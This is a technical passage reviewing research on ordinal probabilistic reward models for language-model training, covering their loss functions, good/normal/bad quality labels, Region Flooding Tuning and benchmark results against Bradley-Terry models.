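OPRM comes from random utility theory, in which a person's valuation of each option varies randomly and the person picks the option with the higher valuation. In the continuous version, each response has a random quality score on an interval instead of one of nine ratings. Chen and colleagues show that the Bradley-Terry model is the special case of this version in which the difference between the two scores follows a logistic distribution with mean r(x, y⁺) − r(x, y⁻) and scale 1. The probability that the difference is above zero is then the Bradley-Terry probability.

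One way to meet this condition is to draw each response's score independently from a Gumbel distribution, a lopsided bell curve, with the same spread for all responses and a location set by r. By contrast, the general model lets the spread differ from one response to another.

The Bradley-Terry model is a special case of the continuous version, in which scores can take any value. OPRM cannot reproduce it exactly, because the two responses' chances of winning must add up to 1 in a Bradley-Terry model, and in OPRM they fall short of 1 by the probability of a tie.

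### An earlier categorical reward model

Chen and colleagues call their approach a new paradigm, but an almost identical loss appeared in 2023. Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, train a categorical reward model with

L = −log Σᵢ Σⱼ p⁺(i) p⁻(j) t(i, j),

where t(i, j) is 1 if i > j, 1/2 if i = j and 0 if i < j. The only difference in the formula is that a tie earns half. In the worked example, P rises from 0.6 to 0.7 and the loss falls to 0.36. Two identical distributions always have a loss of 0.69, even if both responses are certain to get an 8.

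Their model is based on the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 and has a new output layer with ten values, evenly spaced from 0 to 1. Its outputs aren't digit tokens and have no verbal descriptions. To stabilize training, they also added a small bonus for spread-out distributions.

Siththaranjan and colleagues also had a different purpose, which was to detect hidden context, meaning anything that affects annotators' judgments but that the reward model doesn't see, such as who the annotator is. They imagine a chatbot for college applicants, most of whom come from high-income families and would rather not read about a grant for poorer students. A reward model trained on these users' comparisons scores that information low, although it matters a great deal to the minority who need it. A distribution could show that people value such a response very differently. The spread is meant to represent these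 differences rather than a shortage of data, so it would remain even with unlimited comparisons.

### Does the spread show uncertainty?

Chen and colleagues claim that the variance of OPRM's distribution measures the model's confidence, with wide distributions for ambiguous comparisons and narrow ones for clear preferences. To test part of this claim, they grouped the ratings into bad, normal and good and checked the model's confidence against labels that GPT-4o and people had verified. The average gap between confidence and accuracy was 26.7% for the original Qwen2.5 model with 32 billion parameters and 10.6% for OPRM without quality labels. OPRM's probabilities are therefore more trustworthy, but the test doesn't show that ambiguous pairs get wider distributions. Chen and colleagues also propose subtracting a penalty for spread from the expected rating, but leave this for future work.

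How a developer asks for the rating also changes the spread. Wang, Zhang and Choi found that when GPT-4o wrote a brief explanation before its rating, the standard deviation on RewardBench fell from 0.103 to 0.039, on a scale normalized to 0–1. Accuracy was 87.4% with the explanation and 88.0% without. The judge became much more confident but no more accurate, presumably because the rating followed from whichever reasoning it happened to write. OPRM avoids this problem because it produces the digit immediately, without an explanation first.

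### Do several peaks show disagreement?

Chen and colleagues also argue that a distribution with several peaks can capture disagreement among annotators, but they don't test this. In their example, two annotators prefer the same response, but one labels the pair good and normal while the other labels it good and bad. Without quality labels, these annotators produce the same preference pair, so OPRM can't learn that they disagreed.

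If annotators disagree about which response is better, the comparisons reflect that disagreement but don't determine the shape of the rating distributions. Suppose half prefer response A and half prefer B. OPRM's average loss is lowest, at 0.69, when each response wins half the time and they never tie. This happens if A has probability 0.5 on a rating of 9 and 0.5 on 1, while B is certain to get 5. It also happens if A and B swap distributions, or if A's two ratings are 6 and 4 instead of 9 and 1. Either response can have the two peaks, which arise because the loss gives no credit for ties. If a tie counted as half a win, both responses could be certain to get 5 and the loss would be the same.

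The loss can penalize a model for accurately predicting how annotators' ratings vary. Suppose a strict annotator would rate two responses 5 and 3, and a generous one would rate them 8 and 6. They agree on which response is better and by how much. But OPRM treats the two ratings as independent, so it sometimes compares the strict annotator's 5 with the generous one's 6. If the model assigns equal probability to 5 and 8 for the chosen response, and to 3 and 6 for the rejected one, P is only 0.75. Training would reduce this spread in the predicted ratings.

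Siththaranjan and colleagues prove a related limit: with hidden context, even unlimited comparisons cannot always show which response has the higher average value. If A has value 0 for everyone, and B has value 3 for half the annotators and −1 for the rest, each response wins half the comparisons, and B's average is 1. If B's values are instead 1 and −3, each response still wins half, but B's average is −1. They do not establish when a learned distribution matches the true one.

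Their experiments are more encouraging. In a synthetic test, a hidden coin flip affected the value of some options and not others, and the model gave the affected options the wider distributions. They then used Anthropic's HH-RLHF dataset, where annotators compared some responses for helpfulness and others for harmlessness. They had GPT-3.5 relabel half the data with the opposite goal, so that the prompt no longer revealed which goal applied, and measured

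r² = variance of the average scores / (variance of the average scores + average variance within a distribution).

A lower r² means that more of the variation lies within the distributions. For the categorical model, r² was 0.63 on helpfulness data, 0.53 on harmlessness data and 0.41 on the combination, so mixing the two goals increased the spread. But a model that outputs a mean and a variance had an r² of 0.89 on the same helpfulness data, so the spread depends heavily on how the model represents it.

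The spread of the predicted ratings was still useful. The researchers collected 187 pairs in which one response refused a harmful request and the other complied because of a jailbreak, a prompt designed to get around safety training. The categorical model preferred the harmful response in 32.1% of pairs when they compared the average of each distribution, and in 13.4% when they compared the 1st percentile. Its accuracy on helpfulness stayed at 66.2%.

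People disagree often enough for this to matter. *Diverging Preferences* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2024) found conflicting preferences in 39% of pairs in one dataset and 24% in another, both with several annotators per pair. Most of the conflicts came from differences in taste or vague prompts rather than mistakes. Bradley-Terry models favoured one response about as strongly on disputed pairs as on pairs where people agreed, even after training on every annotator's judgment.

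Zhang and colleagues then trained models that output distributions, again on all the judgments. These models were better at telling divided pairs from agreed ones, with an AUROC 0.16 higher. AUROC is the chance that a method ranks a random divided pair as more divided than a random agreed one. The result supports the general idea behind OPRM's claim, but these models learned from several people's judgments of each pair. GPT-4 was the only rater for the UltraFeedback part of OPRM's training data, so that part contains no disagreement between annotators.

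### Comparison with a Bradley-Terry model

Chen and colleagues also trained a Bradley-Terry model on the same data and the same 32-billion-parameter base. It did 1.1% to 2.1% worse than OPRM across their benchmarks. They repeated the comparison with a 7-billion-parameter model on role-play conversations, using 500 test questions with five to ten responses each:

| Training data | Measure | Bradley-Terry | OPRM |
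|---|---|---|---|
| Role play only | Accuracy on pairs | 70.4 | 71.3 |
| Role play only | Top-scored response is good | 48.6 | 49.4 |
| Role play and general | Accuracy on pairs | 73.8 | 74.4 |
| Role play and general | Top-scored response is good | 51.2 | 54.1 |

OPRM scores higher in every comparison, but by a small margin. With 500 questions, sampling error alone is about 2 points on each figure for the top-scored response. It's unclear how much of the gain comes from the loss, because a Bradley-Terry model's scoring layer is usually trained from scratch, while OPRM reuses what the language model learned about ratings in earlier training. Training OPRM's expected ratings with a Bradley-Terry loss would separate the effect of the loss from the effect of this reuse, but Chen and colleagues don't report that experiment.

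OPRM was faster than the Bradley-Terry model at both training and scoring, despite its extra outputs. Training on 32 Nvidia H200 chips took 6.9 hours for OPRM and 7.3 hours for the Bradley-Terry model. Scoring a test set on four of these chips took OPRM 2.1 minutes and the Bradley-Terry model 5.5 minutes. Chen and colleagues attribute the faster scoring to OPRM being a standard language model, which runs on already optimized inference software more easily than a model with a separate scoring layer does.

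### Where the loss pushes the ratings

In the formula for P, the chosen response's probability on rating k appears once, multiplied by the probability that the rejected rating lies below k. The derivatives are therefore

∂P/∂p⁺(k) = P(rejected rating < k) and ∂P/∂p⁻(k) = P(chosen rating > k).

These say how much a unit of probability on each rating is worth. In the worked example, the values are:

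| Rating | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Worth to the chosen response | 0 | 0 | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.8 | 1 |
| Worth to the rejected response | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Moving 0.1 of the chosen response's probability from 5 to 6 raises P by 0.04, because it turns ties with the rejected response's 5 into wins. Moving that 0.1 from 6 to 7 does not change P. In general, moving an amount ε from k to k + 1 raises P by ε × p⁻(k).

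Chen and colleagues slightly overstate the effect of training when they conclude that it drives the chosen response toward 9 and the rejected one toward 1. Moving in those directions never lowers P, but it raises P only where the two distributions still overlap. If the chosen response has all its probability on 7 to 9 and the rejected one on 1 to 3, P is already 1 and further separation can't raise it. A real network leaves some probability on every rating, so the pressure to separate them weakens but does not quite disappear.

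Pairs of two good responses are harder. Suppose both responses have probability 0.5 on 7 and 0.5 on 8, so that P is 0.25 and the loss is 1.39. Each unit of probability the rejected response has on 8 adds nothing to P, while a unit on 7 adds 0.5 and a unit on 6 or below adds 1. Moving the rejected response to 6 or below therefore lowers the loss. Moving the chosen response to 9 and leaving the rejected one at 7 or 8 would lower it just as much, but the loss doesn't favour that outcome. It also doesn't stop the rejected response from falling below 6. Once the chosen response has even a little probability on the lower ratings, the loss is lowest when the rejected response is rated 1, however good it is.

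More generally, P depends only on the order of the ratings. If we replace the ratings 8, 7, 5 and 2 in the worked example with 4, 3, 2 and 1, P is still 0.6, but the expected ratings fall from 6 and 4.4 to 2.5 and 2. The scale is now bounded, but the comparisons still don't determine where on it a pair of responses belongs.

### What anchors the scale

In practice, OPRM's ratings do seem to mean something. Chen and colleagues show scores for three prompts. For each prompt, the chosen response comes first:

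| Question | Answer | Correct? | Bradley-Terry | OPRM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Area of a rectangle | 50 | yes | 0.03 | 7.04 |
| Area of a rectangle | 250 | no | −2.70 | 3.63 |
| Is (x^y)^z = (x^z)^y? | yes | yes, for positive x | −0.96 | 7.85 |
| Is (x^y)^z = (x^z)^y? | no | no | −0.39 | 3.84 |
| Fill the gap in a sentence | "has sent", options explained | yes | 0.24 | 8.08 |
| Fill the gap in a sentence | "has sent", shorter | yes | −1.12 | 6.76 |

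OPRM scores all four correct answers above both wrong ones, and it gives the correct grammar answer that lost its comparison 6.76 rather than a score near 1. The Bradley-Terry model scores the wrong answer about exponents above that grammar answer. These examples are hand-picked, but the paper also tests 100 good and 100 bad responses selected by experts. OPRM trained without quality labels generally scored the good ones above 5 and the bad ones below.

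Since the loss doesn't supply this level, it presumably comes from the prompt and the original language model. The prompt states that 7 to 9 means good performance, and language models are trained on many reviews and marked essays in which higher numbers go with better work. The untrained judges that Wang, Zhang and Choi tested could order responses well by rating them from 1 to 9. We can't tell how much the prompt's wording contributes, because Chen and colleagues don't report results without the description of the scale.

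The way training adjusts the network also helps preserve the starting level. The nine probabilities come from nine raw outputs, one per digit, and raising the output for rating k changes P at a rate of

p⁺(k) × [P(rejected rating < k) − P].

Because of the factor p⁺(k), training barely changes the probability of a rating that has almost none. In the worked example, training moves the chosen response's probability from rating 5 to rating 7 and leaves rating 9 alone, although 9 is worth the most. So if the language model starts with sensible ratings already in the right order, training is unlikely to move them far.

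But training on comparisons can't correct ratings that start at the wrong level, and it can make accurate ratings worse. The answer 418 to 17 × 24 is wrong, but it won its comparison, so OPRM's loss pushes its rating up just as it would for a correct answer that won.

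## How good, normal and bad labels steer the rating distribution

Two "bad" labels are enough to stop the wrong answer 418 from rising in rating. *Learning Ordinal Probabilistic Reward from Preferences* divides OPRM's nine ratings into a region for each quality label, with 1 to 3 for bad, 4 to 6 for normal and 7 to 9 for good. These ranges match the ones in the prompt. Region Tuning trains the model to move each response's probability into its label's region. Chen and colleagues loosen this rule in their final method, Region Flooding Tuning, because they think the strict version removes a useful property of OPRM's loss.

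### Counting only the wins that fit the labels

Region Tuning keeps OPRM's loss, −log P, but counts fewer wins toward P. A win counts only if both ratings lie in the regions of their labels:

P = Σ p⁺(i) p⁻(j), over all i in the chosen response's region and j in the rejected response's region with i > j.

In the example from the previous section, the chosen response has probability 0.5 on 7 and 0.5 on 5, and the rejected one has 0.2 on 8, 0.4 on 5 and 0.4 on 2. Without labels, P is 0.6 and the loss is 0.51. The labels change this as follows:

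| Labels (chosen, rejected) | Draws inside both regions | Counted probability | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| good, normal | 7 beats 5 | 0.2 | 1.61 |
| good, bad | 7 beats 2 | 0.2 | 1.61 |
| normal, bad | 5 beats 2 | 0.2 | 1.61 |
| good, good | 7 loses to 8 | 0 | infinite |
| normal, normal | 5 ties with 5 | 0 | infinite |
| bad, bad | none | 0 | infinite |

The counted probabilities add up to 0.6 because every win belongs to exactly one of the six combinations. The infinite losses occur because the example uses counted probabilities of exactly zero. A real network gives every digit some probability, so the loss is large but finite. For example, it is 6.9 when the counted probability is 0.001.

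Equal labels also keep training from pushing a good response toward 1 just because it lost to a better one. With the labels (good, good), a rejected rating of 6 or below gets no credit, so the loss is lowest when the rejected response is rated 7 or 8 and the chosen one is rated higher. Likewise, with the labels (bad, bad), 418 gets a rating of 2 or 3 and "41" gets a lower one.

### A label loss and a comparison loss in one

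OPRM treats the two ratings as independent, so the counted probability is a product:

P(chosen rating in its region) × P(rejected rating in its region) × P(chosen rating higher, given that both are in their regions).

The loss is therefore the sum of a label term for each response and a comparison term. If the labels differ, every rating in the higher region exceeds every rating in the lower one, so the last factor is 1 and the comparison term is zero. For (good, normal), the example gives −log 0.5 − log 0.4 = 0.69 + 0.92 = 1.61. On these pairs, Region Tuning is equivalent to training a three-way classifier. The comparison term contributes only when the labels are equal and so don't determine which response is better.

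This has the same structure as the sum of label and comparison terms described earlier, but the developer doesn't have to choose λ because the terms follow from one probability and have equal weight.

Labels can also correct ratings that comparisons leave alone. Suppose OPRM gives 418 a probability of 0.98 on 6 and 0.02 on 3, and is certain that "41" deserves a 1. The chosen response always wins, so the loss without labels is zero and nothing changes. With the labels (bad, bad), only the 3 counts, and the loss is 3.91. Raising the network's raw output for rating k lowers the loss at a rate of

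q(k) − p⁺(k),

where q(k) is the share of the counted probability that comes from a chosen rating of k. Here q(3) is 1, so the rate is 0.98 for rating 3 and −0.98 for rating 6. Unlike a comparison, a label can raise a rating that has almost no probability, because the counted probability is then almost as small and the ratio between them is not.

### Why the loss is flat inside a region

In the example with the labels (good, normal), a unit of the chosen response's probability on 7, 8 or 9 is worth 0.4, which is the probability that the rejected response gets a normal rating. Without labels, a unit on 7, 8 or 9 is worth 0.8, 0.8 or 1.0 respectively.

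The reason is easier to see on a grid with the chosen rating on one axis and the rejected rating on the other. The grid has 81 cells, and 36 of them are wins, where the chosen rating is higher. When the two responses have different labels, the region is a square of 3 × 3 cells, all of them wins. Every chosen rating in the region is paired with the same three rejected ratings, so all three chosen ratings are worth the same. The same is true for the rejected response, whose normal ratings are worth 0.5 each in the example.

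Region Tuning still moves probability into the right region, but its loss doesn't depend on how the probability is spread within that region. The loss is zero if the model is certain that a good response rates 7 and a normal one rates 6, and it is also zero if the ratings are 9 and 4. Chen and colleagues argue that training then stagnates because it no longer pushes the two ratings apart. Their worry is reasonable, since a gap of 1 between a good response and a normal one leaves little room for error on responses the model hasn't seen.

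Pairs with equal labels don't have this problem because their wins already form a small triangle. For (good, good), the wins are 8 over 7, 9 over 7 and 9 over 8, so a chosen 9 beats two of the allowed ratings and a chosen 8 beats one.

### Widening the square to a triangle

Region Flooding Tuning adds cells around the square until the counted area is a triangle. Chen and colleagues compare the process to breadth-first search, an algorithm that spreads outward from a starting point one step at a time. They draw the result in a figure and describe it in words but give no formula. The Hugging Face page for ritzzai's *OPRM-RgFT-72B*, the largest public model trained this way, has an empty description. Reproducing the method requires taking the exact cells from the figure or from the code repository linked in the paper.

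The purpose of the method still restricts the shape:

- It has to contain the whole square, since the flooding only adds cells.
- It can contain only wins, or training would reward the wrong order.
- A higher chosen rating has to count against more rejected ratings, at least somewhere in the region, or the loss stays flat.
- It has to leave out some wins, or the labels have no effect.

Chen and colleagues also mention a "symmetric lower triangular geometry of consistent size". The simplest shape that fits all this is the smallest symmetric triangle around each square. Let t be the highest rating in the chosen response's region and b the lowest in the rejected response's region. A chosen rating i and a rejected rating j then count if

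i ≤ t, j ≥ b and (t − i) + (j − b) ≤ 4.

This gives 15 cells for each combination of different labels. For (good, normal), both ratings must lie between 4 and 9, and the chosen one must be higher. For (normal, bad), the same rule applies with ratings between 1 and 6. For (good, bad), the chosen rating must be at least 4 points higher than the rejected one. This formula is a reconstruction, and the claims below about the triangle depend on it.

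With the labels (good, normal), the counted probability in the example stays at 0.2, but the chosen response's ratings are no longer worth the same:

| Chosen rating | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No labels | 0 | 0 | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.8 | 1.0 |
| Region Tuning | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.4 |
| Triangle | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.6 |

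A 9 is now worth 0.2 more than an 8, because the rejected response has a 0.2 probability of being rated 8, which only a 9 beats. For the rejected response, a rating of 4 is worth 1.0, and ratings of 5 and 6 are worth 0.5 each.

The slope comes entirely from probability outside the rating range for a response's label. If the rejected response had all its probability between 4 and 6, a chosen rating of 7, 8 or 9 would again give the same loss, with or without flooding. So flooding, like OPRM's original loss, helps to separate two responses while their distributions still overlap, but it does almost nothing to separate them further once both are within the ranges for their labels.

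### What the widening gives up

Every added cell is an outcome that contradicts at least one label. With the triangle, the loss can reach zero for a much wider range of ratings:

| Labels (chosen, rejected) | Chosen rating can be | Rejected rating can be | What the labels still require |
|---|---|---|---|
| good, normal | 5 to 9 | 4 to 8 | a win, with neither response bad |
| normal, bad | 2 to 6 | 1 to 5 | a win, with neither response good |
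| good, bad | 5 to 9 | 1 to 5 | a lead of at least 4 |

For (good, normal), a certain 9 against a certain 8 has zero loss, even though the annotator labeled the rejected response normal. The triangle contains exactly the wins that would count if the annotator had labeled each response "good or normal". The labels (good, bad) keep more of their effect because they require a lead of at least 4, which is impossible when both ratings are in the same region. This depends on the triangles being the same size. If the triangle for (good, bad) extended to the line of ties, it would contain all 36 wins, and the two most informative labels would have no effect.

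The loss pushes ratings in a better direction than these ranges suggest. For a (good, normal) pair, it most favors a rating of 9 for the chosen response and 4 for the rejected one, and it gives no credit for rating the rejected response 3 or below. This gives a normal response that loses to a good one a floor of 4, which OPRM's original loss doesn't provide.

As a side effect, training pushes a normal response toward 4 if it lost to a good one and toward 6 if it beat a bad one. Two normal responses of equal quality could therefore end up at opposite ends of the normal region because of their opponents. Region Tuning without flooding doesn't have this bias. Pairs of normal responses may counteract the bias, since both ratings have to stay between 4 and 6, and a network that sees many similar responses should average some of it out.

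### Training on partly labelled data

Labelled and unlabelled pairs can share one loss, because the only difference between them is which wins count:

L = −log Σ p⁺(i) p⁻(j), over all (i, j) in A.

For an unlabelled pair, A contains all 36 wins. For a labelled pair, A contains only the square or triangle for the pair's labels. Labels can only shrink A, so they never lower a pair's loss.

Chen and colleagues tested this with 31,000 role-play examples that had expert labels and an equal number of unlabelled pairs from general conversations. The scores come from the same role-play test as before and average the accuracy on pairs with three measures of how often the top-scored or bottom-scored response had a suitable label:

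| Method | Role play only | With unlabelled general pairs |
|---|---|---|
| Bradley-Terry | 63.5 | 66.3 |
| Bradley-Terry, weights from labels | 64.2 | 67.9 |
| OPRM | 64.3 | 68.1 |
| OPRM with Region Flooding Tuning | 65.4 | 70.2 |

The extra pairs helped every method, so most of the rise from 65.4 to 70.2 probably comes from having more data. The advantage of Region Flooding Tuning over plain OPRM grew from 1.1 to 2.1 points, which at least suggests that adding unlabelled pairs doesn't cancel the benefit of the labels. With 500 questions, though, that growth could easily be noise.

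A developer with a small budget would also want to know how few labels are enough. Measuring that requires varying the share of labelled pairs within one domain. Here the labelled and unlabelled pairs came from different domains. The test covered only the labelled one, so it doesn't show whether labels on role play also put the ratings of general conversations at the right level.

### Two labels for one response

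Sometimes an annotator can't decide whether a response is good or normal, or two annotators disagree. Chen and colleagues propose giving the response both labels and counting the wins for every combination the labels allow. They leave this for future work.

Suppose the chosen response in the example is good and the rejected one is either normal or bad. The wins of 7 over 5 and 7 over 2 both count, so the counted probability is 0.4 and the loss is 0.92, compared with 1.61 for (good, normal). If both responses have all three labels, the loss is 0.51, the same as for an unlabelled pair. The same rule would cover a pair with only one labelled response, because the other could be given all three labels.

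Giving a response two labels makes sense if the annotator is unsure, but it works less well when annotators disagree. If one annotator says normal and another says bad, the loss does not penalize OPRM for putting all the probability in one of those regions. Region Tuning on each annotator's labels separately would preserve the disagreement. With (good, normal) from one annotator and (good, bad) from the other, the average loss is lowest when the rejected response has probability 0.5 in each of the normal and bad regions. OPRM can therefore learn a distribution with two peaks from quality labels, which it cannot do from preference pairs alone in this case.

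Flooding probably removes that incentive. With the triangles above, putting all the probability on 9 for the chosen response and on 5 for the rejected one satisfies both annotators, and the loss is zero without any split.

### Removing the flooding and moving the boundaries

Chen and colleagues tested a version trained without flooding on PPE Correctness, a benchmark of tasks with checkable answers, such as mathematics and coding, with 32 responses per prompt. It scored 1.0 to 2.9 points lower than the version with flooding, and the drop was largest where the responses differed only slightly. On the same benchmark, using labels with flooding had gained 1.1 to 2.1 points over OPRM without labels. Region Tuning alone may therefore order responses no better than OPRM without labels.

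The drop fits their explanation that the model learns too little about order from a flat loss, but wrong labels could also explain it. GPT-4o produced most of the labels for general data, and some are surely wrong. A square would force the model to learn many wrong labels that a triangle lets it ignore, so flooding might help by weakening the labels rather than by restoring a slope. One could separate these explanations by keeping the square but giving more credit for larger leads inside it, which would restore the slope without relaxing the labels.

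The position of the boundaries seems to matter much less. In another test, Chen and colleagues used ratings from 0 to 9, with 0 to 3 for bad, 4 and 5 for normal, and 6 to 9 for good. The 32-billion-parameter model averaged 73.8 over four benchmarks, compared with 73.9 with equal regions. Scores on individual benchmarks differed by at most 0.5 points, some higher and some lower.

We would expect roughly this from the loss. When two labels differ, Region Tuning depends only on the total probability in each region, and the network can put any total on two digits as easily as on three. Hand-set values are more restrictive when the reward is a single number. *Beyond Binary Preferences* (2026) criticizes the fixed margins and weights that developers attach to comparison grades, and instead learns these values from the data, with competitive or better results.

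The boundary test also doesn't measure changes in what the scores mean, because all four benchmarks only check how a model orders responses to the same prompt. Moving the lower edge of the good region from 7 to 6 changes what a score of 6 means, so a developer who accepts every response above a cut-off would have to move the cut-off too.

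## What the experiments with good, normal and bad labels found

Chen and colleagues trained OPRM at four model sizes on the same preference pairs, with and without quality labels. The difference between the two versions is the best available estimate of the labels' effect. On general data, the labels barely changed the average benchmark score, lowering it slightly at three of the four sizes. The labels helped more in a smaller study where experts supplied them, and in tests of whether a response's score matches its label.

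### The training data and the four benchmarks

The general training set has about 130,000 preference pairs. Most come from UltraFeedback and from Skywork Reward Preference 80K, a filtered collection of pairs on chat, safety, mathematics and code. The base models are from Qwen2.5, a family of open language models that Alibaba released in 2024, and have 7, 14, 32 or 72 billion parameters (7B to 72B below). Chen and colleagues used Region Flooding Tuning (RgFT) for the versions with labels. Most of the labels came from GPT-4o.

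They tested the models on four benchmarks:

| Benchmark | What the reward model has to do | Responses per prompt |
|---|---|---|
| RewardBench | pick the better response in chat, difficult chat, safety and reasoning | 2 |
| PPE Preference | pick the response that people preferred | 2 |
| PPE Correctness | pick a correct response to a task with a checkable answer | 32 |
| RMB | pick the more helpful or more harmless response | 2 or 5 |

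The overall score is the plain average of the four. All four compare only responses to the same prompt, so they can show whether labels help or hurt the ordering of responses, but not whether labels fix the level of the scores, which is the main reason to collect labels.

The paper's abstract claims an improvement of 2.9% to 7.4% over earlier reward models. The 2.9% figure comes from the 32B model trained without quality labels, which averaged 74.2. The version trained with labels averaged 73.9. Part of the lead is not due to OPRM, since a Bradley-Terry model trained from the same base model on the same pairs averaged 72.7, more than a point above the best earlier model.

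The models OPRM is compared with are also old by now. GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Gemini 1.5 Pro and the specialised reward models date from 2024, and the newest baselines come from a DeepSeek paper of April 2025. OPRM does not lead on every benchmark, even against these models. On RewardBench, the 32B model scored 91.3 without labels, behind Nvidia's Nemotron-4-340B-Reward at 92.0 and Skywork-Reward-Gemma-2-27B at 93.8. On PPE Correctness, the version with labels scored 67.3, which Chen and colleagues call state of the art, but DeepSeek's 27B Bradley-Terry model was close behind at 66.7.

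Some of the baseline figures are unreliable. In the detailed RewardBench results, the four part scores average 87.1 for DeepSeek-BTRM-27B and 81.7 for DeepSeek-PairRM-27B, but the paper swaps the two totals. The row for CLoud-Gemma-2-27B repeats another baseline's part scores, which don't average to the total listed. OPRM's part scores do average to its totals, so these errors don't affect the comparison between its two versions.

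### What changed when the labels were added

These are the changes in points from OPRM without labels to OPRM with RgFT:

| Model size | RewardBench | PPE Correctness | RMB | Average of all four benchmarks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7B | −1.6 | +1.1 | −1.4 | −0.1 |
| 14B | −2.0 | +1.3 | −1.0 | −0.3 |
| 32B | −2.4 | +1.2 | −0.8 | −0.3 |
| 72B | −0.2 | +2.1 | +0.7 | +0.7 |

PPE Preference scores also rose at every model size, by 0.7 points for the 32B model. So the labels raised scores on both PPE benchmarks, lowered them on RewardBench and mostly lowered them on RMB, and these changes nearly cancel out.

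PPE Correctness has the most consistent gain. It combines five tests: MMLU-Pro (exam questions in many subjects), MATH (competition mathematics), GPQA (graduate-level science), MBPP-Plus (short Python programs) and IFEval (instructions whose fulfilment a program can check). The labels changed them as follows:

| Model size | MMLU-Pro | MATH | GPQA | MBPP-Plus | IFEval |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7B | −0.4 | +1.5 | −0.4 | +4.0 | +0.7 |
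| 14B | +2.8 | +3.3 | +0.2 | −0.4 | +0.5 |
| 32B | +2.1 | +3.6 | +0.6 | +1.0 | −1.6 |
| 72B | −0.6 | +1.2 | +0.4 | +7.9 | +1.7 |

Only MATH improved at every size. The largest gain on the benchmark, 2.1 points at 72B, comes mostly from a 7.9-point gain on programming. Without programming, the overall gain would be about 0.5 points. The 72B model without labels scored oddly low on programming, at 54.1 against 59.0 for the 7B model. The labels may have fixed a real weakness, or that training run may have gone badly and another would have done better without labels.

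### Noisy labels and the drop on reasoning

Chen and colleagues attribute the uneven results to noise in GPT-4o's labels. For mathematics and code, they checked responses against the known answers and changed the label of every wrong response to bad, but they couldn't do this for subjective tasks. If they are right, the labels should help where answers can be checked, as on PPE Correctness, and may hurt elsewhere.

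The parts of RewardBench contradict this. Its Reasoning part consists of mathematics and code, and it is the only part that fell at every size:

| Model size | Chat | Chat Hard | Safety | Reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7B | −0.9 | +0.2 | +0.2 | −5.7 |
| 14B | +0.3 | +1.3 | +2.0 | −11.6 |
| 32B | −1.6 | +0.9 | −0.4 | −8.3 |
| 72B | +0.5 | +3.1 | +1.6 | −5.9 |

Scores on the difficult chat questions, where most answers can't be checked against a key, improved at every size, and safety scores improved at three of the four. The drop on Reasoning is far too large to be sampling error, and large enough to decide the overall result. Reasoning is one of four parts of one of four benchmarks, so each point on it counts for 1/16 of a point overall. If the Reasoning score hadn't changed, the labels would have raised the overall average at every size, by roughly 0.2 to 1.1 points.

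The RMB results fit the explanation about noise a little better. The 7B and 14B models lost 2 to 3 points on the harmlessness tests, which are matters of judgment, and gained slightly on helpfulness. But the 72B model gained 2.9 points on harmlessness with five responses and 1.0 with two, although its training labels came from the same process.

A different explanation is that the models may have learned GPT-4o's idea of a good solution along with its mistakes. GPT-4o, which produced the labels, scores 86.6 on the Reasoning part of RewardBench when it acts as the judge itself. OPRM scored between 92.2 and 96.7 there without labels and between 84.6 and 88.4 with them, so all four models trained with labels were within 2 points of GPT-4o. The manual check wouldn't fully prevent the models from learning GPT-4o's mistakes, because it only lowered the labels of wrong answers. A correct solution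 that GPT-4o had underrated kept its low label.

This can't be the full explanation either. GPT-4o scores only 57.6 on PPE Correctness, yet OPRM with labels stayed well above that and improved. The MATH and Reasoning results moved in opposite directions although both involve mathematics, and Chen and colleagues don't discuss the conflict. An investigation could start by separating the mathematics and code scores within Reasoning and by examining the labels on the training pairs that most resemble Reasoning.

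### Labels alone, comparisons alone, and both

A model that trains on labels has more information than one that trains on pairs, so any gain could come from the extra information instead of from RgFT. To check this, Chen and colleagues trained two classifiers on the same data. Both predict whether a response is good, normal or bad. Hard classification then scores the response by its most likely label. Averaged classification uses the probabilities, with a value for the centre of each region:

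score = 2 × P(bad) + 5 × P(normal) + 8 × P(good).

A response with probabilities of 0.1, 0.3 and 0.6 gets a score of 6.5. The results for the 32B model are:

| Method | RewardBench | PPE Preference | PPE Correctness | RMB | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hard classification | 71.0 | 43.9 | 46.6 | 55.7 | 54.3 |
| Averaged classification | 85.4 | 61.5 | 64.3 | 71.3 | 70.6 |
| OPRM with RgFT | 88.9 | 64.6 | 67.3 | 74.8 | 73.9 |
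| OPRM without labels | 91.3 | 63.9 | 66.1 | 75.6 | 74.2 |

Averaged classification trailed RgFT by 3.3 points, and hard classification trailed it by 19.6. The paper's discussion swaps the two classifiers and states that hard classification did better, trailing RgFT by 3.3 points.

Hard classification does badly because it produces only three scores. It scored 43.9 on PPE Preference, below the 50 that random guessing would give, presumably because two responses with the same label tie and ties count as errors. Averaging removes nearly all the ties and raises the overall score by 16.3 points, without changing what the model learned from.

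Chen and colleagues conclude from the remaining 3.3 points that RgFT contributes something beyond the labels. That's fair, but the classifiers also aren't trained on which of two equally labelled responses is better, so the gain could come from those comparisons. The last row of the table suggests that much of it does, since OPRM was trained without quality labels and still has the highest average. For ordering responses, training on pairs alone gave 74.2, labels alone 70.6, and both together 73.9.

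On PPE Correctness the order is different and more favourable to RgFT. Averaged classification scored 64.3, Region Tuning without flooding about 65.5, OPRM without labels 66.1 and RgFT 67.3. Here, combining labels with pairwise preferences beat using either alone, but only with flooding.

### Role play with labels from experts

The labels had a better chance in the role-play study, where six experts judged the responses. The overall scores given earlier for its four methods are averages of these measures:

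| Method | Pairs in the right order | Top-scored response is good | Top-scored response is not bad | Bottom-scored response is bad |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random scores | 50.0 | 25.5 | 31.3 | 68.7 |
| **Role play only** | | | | |
| Bradley-Terry | 70.4 | 48.6 | 51.3 | 83.6 |
| Bradley-Terry with weights | 71.0 | 49.3 | 52.3 | 84.2 |
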